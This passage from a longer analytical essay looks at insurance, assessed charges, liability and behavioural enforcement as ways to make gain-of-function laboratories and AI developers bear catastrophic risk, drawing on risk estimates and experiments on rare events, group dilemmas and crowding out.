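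The insurers also seem to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

The Act also illustrates a weakness of insurance, which is that coverage must have a limit. If the law capped the liability of the laboratory in the earlier example at $10 billion, the fair premium would fall from $100 million to $1 million. Halving the risk would then save the laboratory $500,000 instead of $50 million, so the $5 million precaution would again cost more than it saved.

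Insurers would have to cap their cover for gain-of-function research. Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, reports asking a couple of leaders in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, whether they could cover it. They said they could, except for losses large enough to threaten insurers' survival. Pielke notes that one estimate put the economic cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion, about 25 times the capital of the whole reinsurance market in 2022. Farquhar and colleagues accept a cap and want regulators to deal with the most extreme risks. They are also wary of the way American nuclear operators now cover large losses, because the operators must jointly provide more than $10 billion beyond their individual policies but need not set the money aside beforehand, which leaves the industry with a large uninsured risk.

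The market for laboratory insurance would be even smaller than the one for reactors. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a 2026 paper, counts only 14 laboratories working in 2017 on dangerous bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. An insurer might spend more on modelling that risk than it would earn in premiums, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise the models.

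Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a fully covered laboratory has less to lose from an accident. The policy should therefore leave the laboratory to pay the first part of any loss. A harder problem is that a premium that rises after each report of an accident or near miss encourages staff to keep quiet, as a bonus for a clean record does, and other laboratories then learn nothing from the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, but insurers would then have to ignore some of their best evidence about which laboratories are careful and rely on what an inspector can see.

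### A charge set by a central assessor

Alternatively, a public body could estimate the expected harm and charge the laboratory directly. Its experts would convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, the amount a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death.

In principle, a charge set by an assessor avoids the cap on insurance. An insurer can sell only as much cover as it could pay out, but an assessor can charge $100 million a year for research that could cause $1 trillion of damage without anyone having to hold $1 trillion. The charge also covers deliberate misuse. If a terrorist group used a method from a published paper, victims might never trace the attack to that paper, and a court would struggle to decide whether its authors should pay. A charge collected beforehand doesn't depend on tracing the attack or on a court's decision. Gryphon Scientific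 thought that the risks from misuse were at least as large as those from accidents, so insurance against accidents alone might cover less than half of the danger.

However, the assessor would lose nothing if the estimate were wrong. Laboratories could lobby for a low figure and opponents of the research for a high one, and either might succeed because the estimate depends so much on judgement. Research could also move to countries without a charge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay at leading laboratories anyway, and suggest that journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not settle who would make the assessments or whether the money should go to one country when the risk is global.

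### Can anyone know the price?

Both schemes need an estimate of how likely the research is to cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues think that the risks of research are much easier to estimate than its benefits, because experts can at least list the steps that lead from a laboratory accident to a pandemic. Two such estimates for bird flu, published weeks apart in the same journal, differed widely.

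*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated that each laboratory-year of work with a transmissible flu virus has a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. The estimate uses American records of work with dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Staff caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. The paper multiplied that rate by the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely, which simple models put at 5 to 60 percent.

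To estimate the deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's population and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. Their expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They presented the estimate as an illustration for others to challenge, and acknowledged that better containment might make the true risk lower.

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam did this kind of research, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He used the same records but calculated the risk per worker instead of per laboratory, then lowered his estimate for each of several precautions.

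| Step | 2014 estimate | 2015 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental infections | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Under 1 in 70,000 worker-years, because none of the four involved a virus |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | No reduction | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | No reduction | Divide by about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | No reduction | Divide by 5 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60 percent | The same, then divide by 100 because treated staff shed less virus, by 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus is adapted to ferrets |
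| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01 to 0.1 percent | Under 1 in 33 billion |

At their closest, the two results differ by a factor of more than three million. Part of the gap arises because one estimate describes typical high-containment laboratories and the other a single unusually well-equipped one. But several of the reductions are guesses. Fouchier admits that nobody has measured how much safety the cabinets and training add, and assumes a factor of at least ten.

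Multiplying the reductions also assumes that the measures fail independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Fouchier thinks an exposure is unlikely to go unnoticed. If one in ten went unnoticed, and the two measures had no effect in those cases, the risk would be about 50 times as high as this calculation suggests.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected to the first step. They noted that when nobody has observed an event, its true rate could be anywhere from zero to three divided by the number of laboratory-years. Here the upper limit is about 0.15 percent, not far below their original figure of 0.2 percent. They added that laboratories often fail to report infections, and that viruses had infected staff at high-containment laboratories in several other countries.

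Neither side was disinterested. Fouchier's funding and research depended on the answer, and Lipsitch and Inglesby were arguing publicly for the pause.

The charge could end most projects or barely affect them, depending on which estimate of the risk is used. If a pandemic would cost $16 trillion, the estimate for Covid-19, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a fair charge of $1.6 billion to $16 billion a year for each laboratory, which few projects could survive. Fouchier's figure implies less than $500. If liability were capped at $10 billion, the premium would be $1 million to $10 million using Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures and about 30 cents using Fouchier's.

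*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in this research across the whole United States. At the same $16 trillion, all the American laboratories would share a charge of between $320 million and $16 billion a year. This range is much narrower but still spans a factor of 50, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that Gryphon did not fully endorse the absolute figures in its report.

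An insurer would not have to decide who was right, but the pessimistic estimate would largely determine its premium. If it gave Fouchier's figure a 99 percent chance of being correct and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure a 1 percent chance, the fair premium without a cap would still be $16 million a year. A laboratory that wanted to pay less would have to show the insurer that its cabinets and procedures worked, which is the kind of evidence missing from the dispute. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an explicit but uncertain number is better than the unstated one that reviewers use now, because people can at least see what they disagree about. That is a fair argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for charging laboratories billions of dollars on the basis of a single estimate.

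### Insurance for AI catastrophes

Trout makes a similar proposal for AI. He works for an AI insurance business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article but could benefit from his recommendations. People with insurance tend to take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance can still reduce harm, but only if something is already making companies too careless and the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions more than make up for the moral hazard.

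He expects the largest gains from insuring against catastrophes that hurt outsiders. A company whose product injures its customers may lose their business, but it loses no sales from bystanders who were never customers. Managers also hold their posts for only a few years, so they have little reason to spend money preventing an accident that will probably not happen in that time. A premium puts some of the cost of a possible future accident into the current year's budget.

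Trout worries less about the judgment-proof problem in AI than about the race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that rivals can copy for free. He takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest technology companies could pay that themselves, though in 2025 several startups probably could not. His ranking depends on the $20 billion figure, because a $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of even the largest of these companies.

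Trout favours a narrow mandate that would require only the few companies at the frontier to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. Unlike ordinary policies, these could not exclude biological or nuclear harm or the failure of critical infrastructure. A company also could not buy its cover from a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since such an insurer would be unlikely to challenge the parent's decisions. He thinks a broad mandate covering routine harms up to about $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would compete on price, wait for claims to come in and spend little on preventing a disaster.

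Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. He expects nobody would offer cover much above $500 million. He would therefore press AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make existing insurers form a pool if the companies did not. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each company $120 million to $200 million a year.

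Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical. They cite the record of insurance against cyberattacks, which Trout discusses at length. Insurers struggled to tell which companies had good security, so they based premiums largely on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry, and careful companies saved little on their premiums. Insurers also hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information after an attack, which reduced what the clients owed but made future harm more likely.

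Trout concedes that pricing each AI company's risk will be very hard, but argues that even a crude premium based on scale would discourage companies from deploying so much so quickly, and that insurers can demand specific precautions as a condition of cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers some of the credit for making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard practice. However, break-ins were common enough for insurers to see that this precaution worked. They would find it harder to know what to require against an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Trout finds that insurers price risks reasonably well once they have recognised them, but that they failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the effects of pandemic lockdowns.

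No insurance can cover human extinction. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely, which is plausible only if the two kinds of disaster have similar causes.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested a way to hold AI companies liable for risking disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust its insurance, so ordinary damages give it no reason to worry about anything worse. Weil would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can afford to pay for. These damages would reflect the larger disaster that the company had risked.

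Suppose a company's work creates $100 million a year in expected harm from uninsurable disasters, and causes a smaller accident of the same kind about once in ten years. Punitive damages of $1 billion for each smaller accident would cost the company an average of $100 million a year, matching the expected harm. But a court would have to estimate the same unknown probability as an insurer, and decide that the smaller accident was a sign of the larger danger. If a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, the company would have paid nothing beforehand. The penalty would also give the company a strong reason to hide smaller accidents.

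### What insurers and legislators have done

Insurance depends on liability, because a company that owes nothing for a disaster has nothing to insure. In 2025, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models suggested in a draft report that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. The Institute for Law & AI published comments in response, which reject this and argue that insurance will probably not work without liability.

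Legislators have so far been reluctant to create that liability. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies liable for some harms. The law he signed in September 2025 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it limits financial penalties to $1 million. A company paying $120 million a year in premiums under Trout's mandate would pay that much about every three days. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

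Insurers have also been withdrawing coverage for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS argues that these exclusions amount to a ban for many businesses, which cannot take on activities they are unable to insure. The exclusions are less of a barrier to a large AI developer that can pay ordinary claims itself. An insurer that excludes a risk also stops inspecting and pricing it.

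There are also reasonable objections to strict liability. Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract posted on LexBlog, argues that people who already have health insurance would pay again for much of the same protection, through higher prices that cover companies' liability insurance. The extra cost could outweigh any gain in safety. This objection applies more to everyday injuries than to catastrophes, which ordinary policies could not cover. Liability also does little to encourage safety research whose benefits go mostly to others, as noted in a post from the Institute for Law & AI.

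### From the institution's bill to the bench

Even if the price were accurate, a university or company would pay it, and the person who decides how to run an experiment might never see it. Suppose a laboratory's premium is $1 million and better equipment would halve it. If the laboratory keeps the saving, it has $500,000 more to spend. If the university pays all premiums from a fund to which 50 departments contribute equally, the laboratory's department saves $10,000, and the researcher may not notice.

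Adding the charge to each grant means the researcher feels it more directly, because she has to compete for money with people whose projects carry no such charge. It also affects her while she is choosing what to study, rather than after an accident. For the researcher whose project had a one in a thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion. No funder would support the project with that charge added, so she would apply to do something else, and would not have to give up her career out of conscience alone.

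The insurer would have to rely on conditions such as training, inspections and approved equipment to influence the choices a scientist makes after winning the grant. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a serious accident would harm the scientist enough in other ways to deter recklessness, even if she were fully insured. But this personal penalty is just as unlikely as the accident. If she risks only her career and the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, her expected loss is a thousandth of a career.

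The scheme also depends on what the researcher tells the assessor. She may know better than anyone that her project is dangerous, but she will be charged more if she says so. Farquhar and colleagues suggest charging a single rate for each broad category of research, mainly to save paperwork. This would remove her reason to hide the danger, but she would also pay the same however careful she was.

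## Experiments on rare, delayed and shared harms

A charge for risk changes behaviour only if people respond to expected losses, and people often ignore such losses even when they would suffer them personally. Some factory workers, for example, don't wear their ear protection and lose their hearing over the years. Zohar and Erev (2006), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, asked why safe conduct in routine work depends mostly on pressure and rewards from supervisors, when self-preservation ought to be enough. Their explanation was that people give too little weight to harm that is delayed, to harm that is rare or uncertain, and to harm that falls on others, while a precaution takes time or causes discomfort immediately, every time.

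Hearing loss from factory noise is delayed, but it is not especially rare, and it harms the worker who skipped the precaution. A catastrophe caused by research could be delayed, rare and shared by many people. If people don't protect their own hearing, they seem unlikely to protect distant strangers without a further incentive.

Factory workers can be shown some delayed harms early. OECD's *Findings from experiments on fostering a culture of safety* cites work by Zohar from 1980, in which workers received the results of hearing tests taken before and after a shift. Seeing the results could make them wear ear protection more on later shifts. Virologists can't get similar feedback about pandemic risk, because no test at the end of a workday can show them a small part of that harm.

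### Learning the odds from experience

Most of the laboratory evidence concerns rarity. Psychologists distinguish between decisions from description, in which people read the odds, and decisions from experience, in which they learn the odds by trying the options. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave gambles to 100 students in Haifa. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half could press each of two buttons as often as they liked, seeing one possible outcome per press, before making a choice for real money.

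One gamble offered either a sure loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. Among students who read the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who learned about the options by pressing buttons. Students typically pressed each button about seven times. The chance of seeing no loss in seven presses of the risky button is 0.9^7, or 48 percent, so it would have seemed harmless to about half of them.

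Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives the general rule. If an event has probability p, most samples of k experiences will not include it as long as

(1 − p)^k > 0.5

If an event has a 5 percent chance of occurring in each trial, a sample of up to 13 trials is more likely than not to contain no instance of it. If the chance is one in a thousand, the same is true of samples of up to 692, far more than the forty projects of a long research career.

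One objection is that these students had no bias. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) attributes this view to Fox and Hadar, who suggested in 2006 that people simply do not come across the rare event and choose sensibly given what they have seen. But an experiment that Erev describes suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because telling people the odds did not solve the problem. Participants read that they could take a sure loss of 1 or a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which are equal on average. Before they received any feedback, 51 percent took the sure loss. After five rounds in which they also saw the results, they chose the gamble 65 percent of the time.

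Making a rare loss larger does not necessarily deter people from risking it. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants who learned from experience chose the risky option 79 percent of the time when it carried a rare and extreme loss.

People are more cautious in some one-off decisions. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) cites a classic study in which 83 percent of participants preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. A researcher who reads a risk estimate before deciding whether to start a project faces a similar choice. Once she has done the same procedure three hundred times without incident, she is more like the students with the buttons. She might refuse one project because of its stated risk, then skip a containment step in another that is just as dangerous.

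The difference could also divide laboratory staff from the public. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents and doctors both know this figure, but doctors have also seen many vaccinations go well, so the two may disagree about whether to vaccinate. Similarly, people who read about an experiment with a dangerous virus may fear it more than those who carry it out, even if both groups know the same odds.

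### Lucky escapes

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that near misses can make people bolder rather than more cautious. In one study, participants assessed the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager had made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the lucky manager well above the one whose mission failed. In another, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm that might wreck it. Those who knew that earlier drives through storms had ended without damage were more willing to go on, although that information did not change the stated odds.

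Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found that people tend to become more cautious after a narrow escape if they see it as a disaster that nearly happened, and to relax if they see it as a disaster that did not happen. This suggests that the wording of an incident report can affect how cautious its readers become. "A sample leaked and nobody was infected" sounds reassuring, while "a sample leaked, and nobody was infected because the room happened to be empty" presents the same event as a warning.

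Even a real loss does not reliably make people careful immediately. In experiments that Erev reviews, participants repeatedly chose between a safe option and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. They were least likely to respond to that outcome three rounds after it occurred, and most likely 11 to 16 rounds after. Erev thinks this is because people look for past situations that resemble the present one, and few situations resemble the aftermath of a rare event. A laboratory that has just had an accident may therefore need a firm change of procedure, because remembering the accident may not be enough to make its staff careful.

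Schurr, Rodensky and Erev (2014), in *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior*, found that rare events affect people's evaluations more than their decisions. For example, a researcher could sincerely tell a colleague that an accident would be terrible and still take the risk every week.

### When a group shares the loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) tested whether groups would pay to avoid a shared loss. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they might lose all of it. The table shows how many groups succeeded at each level of risk, and what a student could expect to earn by paying a fair share of €20 in a successful group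 or by paying nothing in a group that failed.

| Chance of loss after failure | Groups that reached €120 | Fair share, group succeeds | Nothing paid, group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The most worrying result is at 90 percent, where half of the groups failed to prevent a nearly certain loss that was well worth preventing. At 10 percent, the students were better off keeping their money, so their refusal to pay was reasonable. A real catastrophe can be worth preventing even when its probability is one in a thousand, because the loss is so large, but no experimenter can impose a loss on that scale. The game therefore shows that groups pay less when the risk is lower, but not whether they would pay enough to prevent a rare disaster that justified the expense.

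Jacquet and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, added delay. Groups that reached the target earned an extra €45 per member. Seven of 10 groups succeeded when the students would receive the money the next day, and 4 of 11 succeeded when they would receive it seven weeks later. None of 11 succeeded when the money would instead pay for planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. The trees changed who benefited as well as when, so the last result does not measure the effect of delay alone. But the researcher with the one-in-a-thousand project is in much the same position, since most of the people she would protect are strangers and many are not yet born.

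*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups usually paid enough to prevent a disaster when they knew the exact amount required, but nearly always paid too little when they knew only that it lay within a wide range. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made much less difference. This is discouraging for research on pathogens and AI, where nobody knows exactly how much precaution would prevent a catastrophe.

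*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser and colleagues, 2014) found that voting helped players preserve a shared pool of money for later groups. Groups of five took money from the pool, and if a group took more than half, the next group got nothing. When players decided individually, a minority who took far more than their share almost always exhausted the pool. When players voted and everyone had to take the median amount, groups consistently preserved it. The vote restrained greedy players, but majority votes can also protect against a laboratory that honestly underestimates a danger, as in the unilateralist's curse. Voting worked less well when it did not bind every player, and no vote binds all the world's laboratories.

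People in these games might fail to cooperate because they distrust each other or because they neglect the danger. Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*. Four players chose 60 times between a reckless and a responsible option. The reckless option had a 98 percent chance of gaining 1 point and a 2 percent chance of losing 60, an average loss of 0.22 points. The responsible option gained nothing and was safe if all four players chose it, but if even one player was reckless, the responsible players also had a 2 percent chance of losing 60 points. Players knew the odds, yet they chose the responsible option only 9 percent of the time.

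In a second version, a simulated alert app protected responsible players from the recklessness of others, so distrust was no longer a reason to be reckless. Players still chose responsibly only 9 percent of the time. Roth and colleagues conclude that neglect of the rare loss mattered more than distrust. In the first round, before anyone had experienced a result, players chose responsibly 28 percent of the time in the basic game and 15 percent with the app. These low rates are a reason not to rely too heavily on stated odds to make people cautious.

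The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, with 338 participants, shows that competition can push people to take large risks. The winner received a prize of 100, which tied players shared, and a setback could wipe out a player's earnings. In a race of average length with the highest level of risk, two players who always chose the safe option would each earn about 59. Two who always chose the unsafe option would each earn about 7 on average, because each had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Participants still often chose the unsafe option.

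In the unplanned analysis of how players responded to their rivals, players who were level with the rival and had just chosen safely had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafely in the next round if the rival had chosen unsafely. Players who began with unsafe choices also tended to keep making them. Because the players' choices affected each other throughout, neither result establishes that one unsafe choice caused the next. But if the pattern is real, the first few teams in a race may influence how everyone after them behaves.

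### Mild and frequent enforcement

If rare losses have little effect on people, frequent ones should have more. Zohar and Erev recommend frequent, immediate and personally meaningful rewards for safe conduct that exceed what people gain by being unsafe. Small penalties for skipped precautions apply the same idea.

Roth and colleagues tested this in a third version of their game, which deducted 1.2 points for every reckless choice. Players chose responsibly 85 percent of the time, up from 9 percent. In a further version, which they added afterwards, a reckless choice lost 1.2 points 95 percent of the time and earned a bonus of 24 points the other 5 percent. This slightly raised the average payoff from being reckless, by 0.06 points, yet players chose responsibly 60 percent of the time. They seem to have cared more about how often recklessness turned out badly than about its average payoff.

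An enforcer usually cannot punish every violator. Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, propose penalizing the earliest violations instead of spreading penalties evenly. If people know the first violator will certainly face a penalty larger than the gain from the violation, nobody wants to be first, so the enforcer may need very few penalties.

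In one experiment, 80 students in groups of four each chose between two unmarked buttons 200 times. One button, which stood for obeying a rule, always gave 1 point. The other gave 3 points, or nothing if the player was punished. In half of the groups, the experimenters punished one violator in each round. If all four players broke the rule, each had a 25 percent chance of punishment and could expect 2.25 points, more than twice the reward for obeying. In the other groups, the experimenters had the same maximum of 200 punishments but used them on the first 200 violations.

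Students broke the rule 67 percent of the time when punishments were spread evenly and 8 percent of the time when every early violation was punished. The second policy also needed fewer punishments, an average of 56 per group rather than more than 190.

The policy depends on detecting violations. Erev and colleagues simulated people who learn from a small number of past results. They varied the chance of detection, raising the fine when detection was less likely so that the average loss from fines stayed at 3 points.

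| Chance of detecting a violation | Fine when detected | Violations, penalties spread evenly | Violations, early ones always pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 60% | 54% |
| 30% | 10 points | 62% | 29% |
| 70% | 4.3 points | 77% | 16% |
| 90% | 3.3 points | 80% | 11% |

When the chance of detection was 10 percent, pursuing every early violation that came to light made almost no difference, even with a severe fine of 30 points. Poor detection would remain a problem even if the offender could afford to pay, so it is different from the judgment-proof problem.

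Erev and colleagues also ran a trial during exams. Their university had been telling proctors to map where students sat, because the map could later support a serious charge of cheating. Proctors usually drew it at the start, when they might otherwise have been watching for the first attempts to cheat. Seven courses each held their exam in two rooms. In one room, chosen at random, proctors waited 50 minutes before drawing the map, which left them free to respond to early cheating with a look, a warning or an order to move seats.

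In all seven courses, students in that room reported less cheating. Their average rating across the courses fell from 2.1 to 1.6. If the change had no effect, the chance of all seven results favouring it would be 1 in 128. However, the ratings were students' impressions of cheating relative to other exams. Erev and colleagues also assumed that proctors would use the extra time to give mild warnings. Erev and Marx later described the trial as reducing cheating, which the students' ratings cannot establish.

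Erev (2018), in *מערכות טכנולוגיות, הסתברות לחרטה ואכיפה ידידותית*, a Hebrew article on technology and what he calls friendly enforcement, describes a trial involving real precautions in 11 Israeli factories. At initial meetings, workers heard about the main safety problems and could say whether they wanted to try the method. Each worker then received 100 tickets for a lottery with a very small chance of a prize, and a supervisor took away one ticket for each breach of a safety rule, such as working without protective glasses. Most workers were happy to take part, and they used protective equipment more after the scheme began. The trial compared the same factories before and after, so other changes could have contributed. One ticket was worth almost nothing, so the workers may have responded mainly to a supervisor noticing the breach.

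Studies of official enforcement find smaller effects. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* examined 6,842 American manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985 and predicted that 10 percent more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2 percent. *How to Punish a Corporation* concludes from research on crime that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, but that the evidence on whether punishment deters individuals at all is largely inconclusive. An inspector who visits occasionally cannot respond to each breach as quickly as a supervisor on the factory floor.

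### Applying this to a research group

A virology group could choose a few precautions that are easy to check, such as having a second person present, recording every possible exposure and testing the biosafety cabinet before use. An AI team could require a completed hazard review before each large training run. Anyone who skipped a step would face a small penalty the same day, perhaps a short pause in the work or a repeat of the whole checklist. Whether such penalties weaken people's own sense of duty is a separate question.

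The expected penalty for skipping a step has to outweigh what the researcher saves by skipping it. If a check takes 20 minutes and the group notices 90 percent of omissions, a penalty of a half-hour delay is enough, since the expected loss is 27 minutes. If the group notices only 5 percent, the delay would have to exceed 400 minutes, and the experiments suggest that people would soon stop worrying about it. Automatic logs can make detection more likely without taking up a supervisor's time. Erev adds that people also need to hear about the breaches that are recorded.

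The best time to agree on the rules is probably before the work starts. Erev notes that people usually intend to be safe when they think about a danger, but lose that intention as they work without incident. While its members are still cautious, a group could set up a system that continues after their caution fades. Penalties, like bonuses and insurance premiums, should not depend on the accidents or near misses that staff report.

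Enforcement is harder when the person in charge wants quick results. The head of a laboratory shares the credit for a fast publication, whereas a factory supervisor may gain little when a worker goes without hearing protection. The head may also have too favourable a view of the group's habits. In the OECD's survey of energy regulators and companies in four countries, people closer to the front line had a lower opinion of their organisation's safety culture. Someone outside the group, such as a biosafety officer, could check the logs, and junior staff could report omissions without going through the head.

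It is uncertain how well these findings apply to research. Most participants were students, online workers or factory staff, and many were playing for only a few dollars, whereas researchers have careers at stake. The rare losses in the games typically had a 2 to 10 percent chance of occurring, at least twenty times the risk in the one in a thousand project. Erev and colleagues cite evidence that people neglect unlikely punishments more as the probability falls, which suggests that the problem would be worse for a catastrophe. However, scientists can read about a danger and discuss it with colleagues, while the students with the buttons could learn only from their own results.

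Frequent enforcement also works only for precautions that somebody has already identified, and the Collingridge dilemma makes identifying them hard. An AI team could become very reliable at the wrong checks. A checklist does not help a researcher decide whether a project should go ahead. That decision is closer to the gambles with stated odds, which some people treat more cautiously than dangers they know from experience. A funder could therefore ask her to read an independent estimate of the risk before she commits to the project, and before years of uneventful work reassure her.

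## Evidence on whether rewards and rules strengthen or weaken a sense of duty

Psychologists and economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where an outside reward or penalty weakens a person's own motive for doing the same thing. Suppose a virology group decides that anyone who skips a safety check must lose half an hour of work. That should deter a researcher who cares only about her time. But a colleague who has always done the check because she thinks it is right may start to see the lost half hour as a fair exchange for skipping it, and on a busy day she may decide to skip the check. If crowding out is common, the small, frequent penalties that worked in laboratory games could make conscientious researchers less careful.

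### Baum's case for inner motives

In 2017, Baum observed that most efforts to promote beneficial AI relied on extrinsic measures, such as regulations and institutional policies. He argued for giving intrinsic measures at least equal weight, partly because researchers' reactions can decide whether an extrinsic measure succeeds. Dog owners, for example, generally obey laws requiring them to clean up after their pets, although officials rarely enforce them. Other laws may provoke defiance. Some people believe that an American constitutional amendment against flag burning would increase it, because burning a flag would become a protest against censorship. Neither example is strong evidence, because dog owners may be avoiding their neighbours' disapproval rather than following their consciences, and the amendment has never been adopted.

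Baum's intrinsic measures include social norms, respected messengers, framing and stigma. A social norm makes AI researchers feel that they ought to pursue beneficial designs. A warning from a respected messenger, such as a leading computer scientist, might persuade researchers who would ignore the same warning from an official. Framing means presenting the message in an appealing way, perhaps by describing a hazard review as good engineering instead of an obstacle. Stigma attaches disapproval to AI that is not beneficial. It is partly an outside penalty, since a researcher can fear her colleagues' disapproval without sharing it, and that penalty works only if they find out what she did.

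Inner motives seem well suited to rare harms because they don't depend on anyone detecting an accident. A funder would need centuries of accident records to tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, but a researcher knows the same day whether she skipped a step. In the decision rule, her discomfort at acting against her own standards adds a term, g, to the reasons for holding back:

p × w × (1 − q) × d + g > c

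In the earlier example, the first part came to 0.004 and her loss from holding back, c, was half a career. g would have to be worth almost half a career to make her halt the project, but only a little more than 20 minutes of her time to make her do a 20-minute check. A norm of ordinary strength could therefore get researchers to take routine precautions much more easily than it could get them to stop a promising project.

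Inner motives have weaknesses too. People tend to become less careful after a long run of uneventful work, and a well-meaning researcher who underestimates a danger will go ahead with a clear conscience.

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) suggests starting with problems that AI researchers already take seriously, such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. Baum expects changing the norms of a whole community to be more effective than persuading its members one at a time. As AI advances, researchers who had learned to care about its effects on society would apply the same concern to more dangerous systems. Baum points out that norms against slavery and racism have lasted, and hopes that norms in AI could become strong enough for some experts to give up high salaries and work in government.

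Engineers who work on self-driving cars may well bring their concern for safety to work on preventing a catastrophe, but their skills may not transfer, because they can learn from frequent small failures and a team trying to prevent a catastrophe may have none to learn from.

### Fines at day-care centres

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed for 20 weeks in *A Fine is a Price*. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

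| Period | Six centres that introduced the fine | Four centres that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness among day-care parents doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design with records for each family and again found more lateness. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine than among the most punctual ones.

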